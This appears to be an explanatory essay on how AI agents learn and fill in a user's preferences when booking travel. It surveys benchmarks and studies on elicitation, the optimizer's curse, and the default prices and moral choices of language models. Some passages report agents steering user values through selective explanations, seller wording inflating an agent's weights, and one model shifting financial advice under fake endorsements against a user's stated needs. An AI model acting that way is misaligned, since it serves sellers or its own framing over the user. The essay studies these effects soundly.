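COSHOP is a benchmark that pairs AI agents with simulated shoppers who follow this model. Each shopper has one target item, which a real person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, search the catalogue, and recommend five items. It succeeds only if the target is among the five and the shopper picks it. The table shows how often agents succeeded with 100 shoppers in each category.

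| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |

The best result was 56%, for GPT-5.2 on clothes. The stronger models had more difficulty learning the shopper's preferences than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when given all the preferences at the start, compared with 28% in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when it could learn any preference by asking, but 28% when some features needed examples or explanations.

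The agents' instructions included a summary of the theory, yet none of the models volunteered explanations, so no shopper formed a preference about a credence feature. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, although it could have continued. In a fifth of its questions, it asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. The examples other models showed often repeated features the shopper had mentioned. Saracay and colleagues replaced the item descriptions in the conversations with complete ones, which raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success from 36% to 46%.

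The benchmark shows that agents don't explain things unprompted, but not that people need ethical criteria explained to them. Saracay and colleagues assigned feature types from purchase histories. They classed a feature as credence if it was rare in the catalogue or if the shopper bought it less often than its share of the catalogue would suggest. "Vegan" and "sustainable" were credence features for every clothes shopper, which seems to suggest that agents do especially badly on ethical criteria, but a committed vegan might not need "vegan" explained.

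Another program, gpt-oss-120b, simulated the shoppers and interpreted the agents' messages. It correctly identified the feature in a question only 74% of the time, so the agents probably did not get credit for some useful questions.

### Turning a description into weights

A language model can also turn the person's description into a formula. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using a description to pick from a long list. In LISTEN-U, the model reads the description and writes a weight for each numerical attribute. A program uses these weights to score the whole list and find the highest-scoring option. The model then reads that option in full, notes where it falls short of the description, and revises the weights. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

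Suppose the traveller writes, "I care about the climate, but I can't be away too long." The program scales each attribute from 0 for the worst of her three trips to 1 for the best.

| | Price weight | Time weight | CO2 weight | Fast flight | Flight with a stop | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.533 | 0.378 | 0.400 |
| Second round | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

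The fast flight scores highest in the first round. The model might then raise the weight on CO2 because 450 kg seems too much for someone who cares about the climate. The train now scores highest, but the model could change the weights back if 13 hours seems too long. The first set of weights implies a price of €0.60 per kilogram of CO2 and the second €0.75, but the traveller gave neither figure. More rounds add no information about her, since all of it comes from one sentence, and the model supplies the rest of the trade-off.

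In LISTEN-T, the model picks the best option from each of several random batches, then picks an overall winner from the batch winners. Because it doesn't use weights, this method allows for preferences that don't fit a weighted sum, but the best option may never be drawn. With 24 batches of 20 from a list of 903 flights, for instance, a given flight has only a 42% chance of appearing.

Jovine and colleagues tested LISTEN-T and LISTEN-U with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on three flight searches, a choice of headphones, and a choice among about 5,000 university exam timetables. For each task, someone with experience of it wrote a description and ranked some of the options by hand. LISTEN-T did better than both a random pick and equal weights on every task. LISTEN-U gave the best results on the timetables and did well on the headphones and one of the flight searches, but failed on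 a student's search for flights from Chicago to New York.

LISTEN-U also had trouble with firm limits. When Jovine and colleagues added a strict budget and required features to the headphone description, its choices became much worse, but LISTEN-T's did not. A weighted sum has the same difficulty with firm limits such as the traveller's refusal to cross picket lines.

The success on timetables is weak evidence about how well people can communicate their preferences, because the model did about as well without the person's description. The list of measures, such as how many students had two exams at once, was apparently enough for the model to guess what anyone running exams would want. The description helped a lot for the headphones, where tastes differ more. Each task also relied on one person's ranking, and the timetable ranking covered only 100 of the timetables.

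### Interviewing first, then comparing

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, ICLR 2026) describes a system for people looking for a home. A language model interviews the person, records firm limits such as the highest acceptable rent, and gives a second program a rough initial estimate of what matters to them. The second program then asks 25 questions about pairs of homes and updates the estimate after each answer.

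One study compared three starting points on property listings from Madrid, using simulated home-seekers. The final score was the share of pairs of homes that the program ranked correctly.

| Starting point | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| The language model sets the weights | 49% |
| The designers set the same weights for everyone | 61% |
| The language model ranks the features, and the program draws random weights based on the ranking | 61% |

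When the language model set the weights itself, the result was no better than guessing, even after 25 further answers. Eichelbeck and colleagues think the program started with too much certainty in wrong weights. Ranking the features avoided this, but its advantage over the designers' fixed weights was well within the margin of error. In their formula, a high rank makes a large weight more likely, but the weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the ranking doesn't indicate whether the person wants a high rent or a low one. Much of the benefit may have come from starting with less certainty.

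LISTEN-U has a similar weakness, because it uses the model's weights without recording how uncertain they are. A planner could turn the traveller's sentence into a range of weights, say 60 to 130 points for emissions, and narrow it by asking the traveller to make a few choices between trips.

### Correcting proposals in conversation

People can often say what is wrong with a proposal even if they couldn't have described what they wanted beforehand. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, studied this with school start times in San Francisco. Their agents had to assign one of three start times to each of ten schools, which gives 59,049 possible timetables. The agents talked to simulated parents, principals and transport coordinators, each with a hidden utility function. A parent might say mornings before eight were hard for the family, but would never mention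 a weight.

In nearly 3,500 conversations, the agents reached the best timetable for the simulated person 65% of the time. With only one exchange, the figure was 17%, even though the simulated person tried to share everything relevant at once. In the lottery experiment, people also wrote their instructions only once and never saw what the agent did with them, so a few rounds of correction might have closed some of the gap there.

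Drossman and colleagues also found that agents with task-specific instructions and tools did better than a general chatbot and needed fewer exchanges, though the advantage shrank with newer models. With ready-made tools, an agent can forbid a start time or change a weight without rewriting the whole formula, which avoids errors that the user wouldn't notice.

These figures are probably too optimistic for real people. Each simulated parent could look up the exact utility of any proposal, so the feedback always reflected the same preferences. A traveller who can't rank the train and the fast flight might object to the emissions when she sees the flight and to the thirteen hours when she sees the train. The agent could then go back and forth between the two without getting closer to an answer.

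### When teaching becomes steering

Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, foresaw a problem with making elicitation too easy. If people form many of their preferences while answering questions, asking fewer questions means they form fewer preferences. An agent that could predict the rest of a person's choices from only two would then give her little chance to work out what she wants. The agent may still have accurate weights, for example by borrowing them from similar people, but she may not understand or accept its advice because she never worked through the trade-offs behind it.

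Carenini and Poole suggest that detailed explanations of the advice could make up for some of this. COSHOP also rewards agents for teaching. But an agent that explains what emissions are and why they matter may affect how much the traveller cares about them. Kanwal and Tran, who call their approach Constructive Alignment, argue that AI systems increasingly help shape what people value and endorse over time, so designers shouldn't treat preferences as fixed targets.

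None of the tests with simulated people can detect this influence. In COSHOP, the target item determines the shopper's preferred value on every feature before the conversation starts, so an explanation can reveal that she wants a vegan sweater but can't make her want one. The simulated parents in Drossman and colleagues' study also had fixed utility functions.

A better test for steering than looking for a change in weights is to give people the same facts in different wording, since people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. An agent could tell one randomly chosen group that the train saves 400 kg of CO2, and another that it cuts emissions by 89%. Both statements are true, and both groups would also see the full table of fares, times and emissions. If the first group then gave emissions an average of 80 points and the second 120, the wording would have changed the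 typical traveller's ticket, because the train and the fast flight tie at 100 points.

The researchers should ask again a week later with a different kind of question, since some shifts fade quickly. They could then show each group the other group's explanation and let people revise their points. If the two groups' averages converged, much of the difference would have come from hearing only one version. If the averages stayed apart, the researchers couldn't tell whether people endorsed their weights or were just sticking to their first answer.

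An agent can influence people through what it chooses to explain as well as through its wording. An agent with five turns can't explain everything, and someone who hears about emissions but not about the airport strike will judge the trips on emissions. The experiment should therefore also vary which attributes the agent explains. It could compare agents built on different models, or agents that do and don't earn a commission on flights. If similar groups ended up giving the attributes different weights, the agent would have influenced the result, whether or not anyone intended it.

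A company can run such a test, but a single user can't. If the points people give to emissions typically vary by about 40 around the average, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 63 people in each group. The traveller can hear an explanation for the first time only once, so she can't find out what she would have said after a different one. The planner can at least store each explanation with the weight she gave after hearing it, so that she or an outside auditor can see what she was told before she answered.

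## What happens when the person's answers do not cover the options the planner finds?

The fast flight sells out, so the planner widens its search and finds a €150 trip that takes 10 hours and emits 450 kg of CO2. It costs €50 less than the flight with a stop but takes an hour longer. At about €27 an hour, the saving outweighs the extra time by €23, so the planner books it. The traveller then discovers that she lands at eleven at night and that her second flight leaves at six in the morning.

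### Three kinds of gap

The interviewer didn't ask her about nights in airports, so this trip has a *missing attribute*. The formula still gives the trip a score, but the night doesn't affect it. The three original trips all connected by day, so the interviewer had no reason to bring it up. Keeney likewise left crowding off the fishermen's list because it seemed unlikely to matter. A short list that suits the options people had in mind when they wrote it can fail on one that turns up later.

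The €150 fare is also a *level outside the range*. Her questions about price ran from €600 down to €200, so a designer has to decide how the planner values lower fares. She never sees this rule, but it determines which flight the planner picks. If the planner extends the straight line, €150 gets a value of 1.125 and the night flight wins by €23. If it caps the value at 1, the last €50 of savings adds no value and the flight with a stop wins by €27.

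Extending the line is probably right for price, since €50 is worth about as much to her just below €200 as just above it. Extending it for time is riskier. Her answers covered journeys of 3 to 15 hours. A 30-hour coach trip would make her miss a day's work, but on the extended line the twentieth hour still counts as €27, the same as the fifth.

Suppose the planner now asks how much she would have to save, beyond the value of the extra hour, to accept the night flight. She says between €10 and €60 and can't narrow it down. The saving is €23, which falls within that range, so she has a *pair she cannot rank*. Her answers now cover the night flight but don't settle the choice, so the planner needs one of the rules for unranked options.

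Some of these gaps are easier for a planner to spot than others. Ordinary software can find levels outside the ranges covered in the interview. The planner can detect a pair of options it can't rank only if the interview let the person give a range or say that they didn't know. A missing attribute is the hardest to find, because someone has to read the listing and notice what the formula leaves out. An agent built on a language model has an advantage here over a booking script that receives only three numbers.

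### Why a longer search makes errors worse

Suppose 100 trips are equally good for the traveller, and the planner's score for each contains an independent error that is zero on average. The errors might come from wrong timetables or from details the formula leaves out. The trip with the highest score will almost certainly be one whose score is too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the top score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.85 for 3 trips and 3.2 for 1,000.

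*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then be chosen with less overestimation. If three options are each one standard deviation better than the next, the planner picks the right one 73% of the time, and the winner's score is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations. The 0.54 figure comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the original paper's 0.22.

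If all the trips are equally good, an inflated score does no harm by itself. It does harm when the planner compares the top-scoring trip with an option whose value it can estimate more accurately. Suppose the traveller already holds a ticket just as good as the other 100, and the errors in the scores of those 100 have a standard deviation of €40. The top-scoring alternative will seem about €100 better than her ticket. If changing the ticket costs €60, the planner will pay the fee and she will gain nothing.

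Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The planner starts from what trips of this kind are usually worth and moves each estimate towards that average:

adjusted value = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the trips' true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. In the example all the trips are equally good, so τ is 0 and the apparent €100 gain disappears.

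Shrinking the estimates toward the average lowers the winner's score but does not change the ranking if every estimate has the same standard error. It can change the ranking when some trips are harder to judge than others. Suppose the true values of trips have a standard deviation of €50. A trip on a familiar airline looks €80 better than average, with a standard error of €25, and a trip on an unknown airline looks €120 better, with a standard error of €75. After shrinking, the advantages are €64 and €37, so the planner should choose the familiar airline.

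To do this, the planner has to know τ and σ. Companies that run many experiments can estimate them from past results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) adjust the amount of shrinking to each experiment at Meta, and report less bias than with existing methods. In a 2025 version of the paper, they warned that Bayesian results depend on the assumed starting distribution, perhaps especially after selection. A planner with a dozen bookings from one traveller has far less data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction also depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value for the winner or the smallest regret.

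Shrinking the estimates doesn't help much when they share an error. Suppose an hour is worth €17 to the traveller, as her answer to the trade-off question implied, but the planner uses €27. A trip that costs €100 more and saves five hours looks €35 better to the planner but is €15 worse for her. Shrinking the €35 by a fifth leaves €28, so the planner still buys the ticket. A longer search makes this mistake more likely because it finds more trips that save time at a cost of between €17 and €27 an hour.

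Missing attributes are worse still, because leaving them out tends to bias the planner towards cheap trips. The night flight presumably costs only €150 because few people want to spend the night in an airport. A planner that searches for low fares without accounting for such drawbacks will keep finding trips that other travellers have rejected for good reasons.

### What models pay for a hotel room

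An agent that reads the full listing doesn't have to count the night as zero. It can use its own estimate, so it matters what language models assume about preferences the person hasn't stated. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured these assumptions with a discrete choice experiment on the models. They took seven attributes from a 2015 study of a hotel in Hong Kong, formed 240 pairs of rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and told each model that a user relied on it to make all their decisions. They then used a logit model to estimate the implied willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars a night.

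| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |

All three models put a lower price on the view than the guests did, and a much higher price on the club and the right to cancel. Reusens and colleagues use the guests only for comparison, which is fair, since people at one hotel a decade ago don't set the standard for today's traveller. The differences between the models are harder to justify. With no information about the user, Llama's price for a refundable room was almost four times Gemini's. Some of these prices are also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the rooms, Llama's price for the view fell from 511 to 193 and GPT-4o's rose from 116 to 365.

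A little information about the user changed the models' implied prices greatly. After three past choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the implied price of club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and about tenfold for Gemini. When the user was a student travelling on a budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, and the other two did so in over 95% of the pairs. For a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied price for club access was HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room on offer, which means that room price had almost stopped affecting its choices. When Gemini was also given the three expensive past choices, it favoured higher prices for their own sake.

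The models were partly following instructions, since the description of the business traveller specified as much comfort as possible. But even a student on a budget might pay a few dollars more to be able to cancel. The models treated a hint as a strict rule, and they could make the same change for a traveller who mentions in passing that her trip is for work.

The seller's wording also affected the prices. Cutting the sentence about breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the price of club access in all three models. Adding a few lines about boats and sunsets nearly doubled Gemini's price for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' prices for it. A hotel can therefore raise the weight an agent gives to a feature by describing it at length. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a cruder version of this effect in a newer model, GPT-5.5, which changed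 its financial recommendations in response to made-up endorsements and urgent language even though it had been told about the user's need for ready cash.

### What models charge for an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or refuse money on a user's behalf in return for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful electric shock. In the waiting scenario, the user had nothing else to do that day and could sit in a room with snacks. The offers ranged from €0.10 to €1,000, and the price of an inconvenience was defined as the sum a model accepted half the time. Cedro and colleagues also varied the prompt, for example by writing it as the user's own request or in another language. The prices for an hour's wait are given below.

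| Model | Original prompt | In the first person | In Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | €0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €1.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €2.59 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €10.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €29.99 |

The highest price under the original prompt is 55 times the lowest. The traveller's €27 was for an hour of travel, so it isn't a fair test of these figures, and Cedro and colleagues had no human answers to compare them with. But some of the answers look wrong by any standard. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Most of the models turned down free money in at least one scenario, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and explained when asked that the offer seemed suspicious. Having the models reason before answering removed much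 of this suspicion but also lowered the average price of an hour.

These defaults would lead the models to choose different tickets in the example of the night in the airport. At Claude's €11 an hour, a seven-hour wait would have to save about €78 to be worthwhile, but the night flight saves only €50. Llama and Gemini would probably take it. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more sensible. In the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers changed the least of the three models' when the researchers reworded the prompt, but they were also the most extreme about the student and the business traveller.

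### Moral defaults

For moral criteria, researchers can compare models with people who answered the same questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the kidney allocation choices from earlier studies of people, including the cases from Boerstler and colleagues. The models agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect, but often differed from them in the cases that divide people.

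In one test, 289 people and 30 runs of each language model compared eight patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. People tended to put age before drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who rarely drank. People in the study did not give one attribute such strict priority, and sometimes passed over a younger patient who both drank heavily and had had cancer. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

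The models' answers also varied much less. Across 14 cases, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of a model's. This result needs care because it compares many people with many runs of a single model, and one person who always followed her own firm view would also vary little. Still, a user who asks the same model again will rarely learn that people disagree about the case.

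The results on indecision bear more directly on delegation. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most among the models. Changing the option to "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. An agent should ask for more information when it meets a gap in the person's answers, but these models seldom did, even when the prompt listed it as a permitted answer.

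Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. With the coin flip allowed, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models also began to express indecision about as often as people did, but mostly in the wrong places. Over 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had not.

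It also taught them about a population. Putting a few of one person's decisions in the prompt did not recover that person's own preferences. A planner that substituted a well-calibrated average of public opinion for this traveller's missing answer about picket lines would still misjudge what the traveller wants.

### Weights from agents playing roles

Some designers go further and let language models supply all the weights. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether such weights are reliable enough to run a clinic. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler. For ten imaginary clinics, each copy rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime on a scale of 1 to 9.

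The first ratings made sense. All three agents rated waiting as more important when the description showed longer waits, and each gave more relative weight than the others to the criterion its role was meant to prioritise. The agents then discussed their ratings for three rounds. Boresta and colleagues had 12 measures of the difference between roles, all clearly positive at the start. After the agents exchanged scores, 3 were still positive and 6 had reversed. When they exchanged arguments too, only 1 was still positive. The discussion looked like deliberation, but it removed the differences that were the reason for having three agents. Simply averaging the scores step by step necessarily preserved all 12 differences, because it moves every agent towards the middle at the same rate.

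In another experiment, agents chose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Their choices depended largely on which option came first. Knowing the waits and opening hours clearly improved predictions of new choices for only two of the six combinations of model and role.

To see whether uncertainty about the weights changed the decision, Boresta and colleagues compared the choice based on average weights with a cautious one that guards against the worst weights in the plausible range. The two differed in 10 of 16 clinic comparisons and in 5 of 6 for the emergency department. In one case, the average weights led to 50 minutes of waiting and 6 of overtime, while the cautious rule led to 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime. Boresta and colleagues did not ask real staff, who might disagree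 just as much about the weights. The clinic agents also rated the importance of each criterion without seeing its range, a flaw that makes people's weights unreliable too. Boresta and colleagues conclude that designers should audit such weights with this kind of comparison before using them.

### Filling the gap or asking

A planner can't avoid having defaults for features that the person's answers don't cover. If its formula leaves out a night in the airport, that night gets a weight of zero, and almost any guess would be better. A listing may also mention sockets, seat width, meals and the colour of the cabin, but someone who has delegated a booking does not want forty questions about it. If she has never thought about seat width, she may make up an answer to get rid of the question. A rough average is good enough for tastes that most people share.

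However, the studies above show that a model's default can depend on which company built it, the language of the request and the length of the seller's description. The user sees only the ticket. She can remember and correct what she said in an interview, but she can't correct a price of €0.20 an hour that she doesn't know exists. Answering a question about the night would take her perhaps two minutes, worth about €1 at her own price for time.

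Which consideration matters more depends on what she could lose, and the planner can often work out part of that without knowing her preference. If it ignores the night flight and books the flight with a stop, she loses at most €23, even if a night on a bench wouldn't bother her. If it books the night flight, her loss has no such limit, because she might be ill or have to give a talk in the morning. The cautious default is therefore to book the best trip that her answers cover and mention the other one afterwards.

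At a fare of €40, the night flight would be €133 ahead before counting the night, so staying with the covered trip could leave her much worse off. If there is a 40% chance that she would take the night flight, and doing so would leave her €60 better off on average, a question is worth about €24, far more than two minutes of her time. The planner needs to ask only about gaps in trips that would otherwise win, which keeps the list of questions short even after a search of 100 trips. The winners of a long search are also the trips most likely to have a drawback her answers don't cover.

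This reasoning works poorly for a strike, because fares can't measure how much she would mind crossing a picket line. Most travellers may not mind, so a default based on the average would ignore the strike, but the few who do mind would object strongly. When people are known to divide sharply over something, the planner has good reason to ask about it, even if the expected loss looks small.

The designer must also decide what triggers the question. The kidney results suggest that the trigger should not depend on the model's own uncertainty. It is safer to have the language model list what each listing contains, then have ordinary software compare that list with the attributes and ranges from the interview and stop the booking when something is missing. Reusens and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, such as randomising the order of the options, checking that a higher price never counts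 in an option's favour, and keeping a person involved. Cedro and colleagues suggest short follow-up questions.

The traveller may not reply before the fare expires, so the planner needs an instruction she gave in advance. "Book the best trip I've already told you enough about" is one she can understand and software can carry out.
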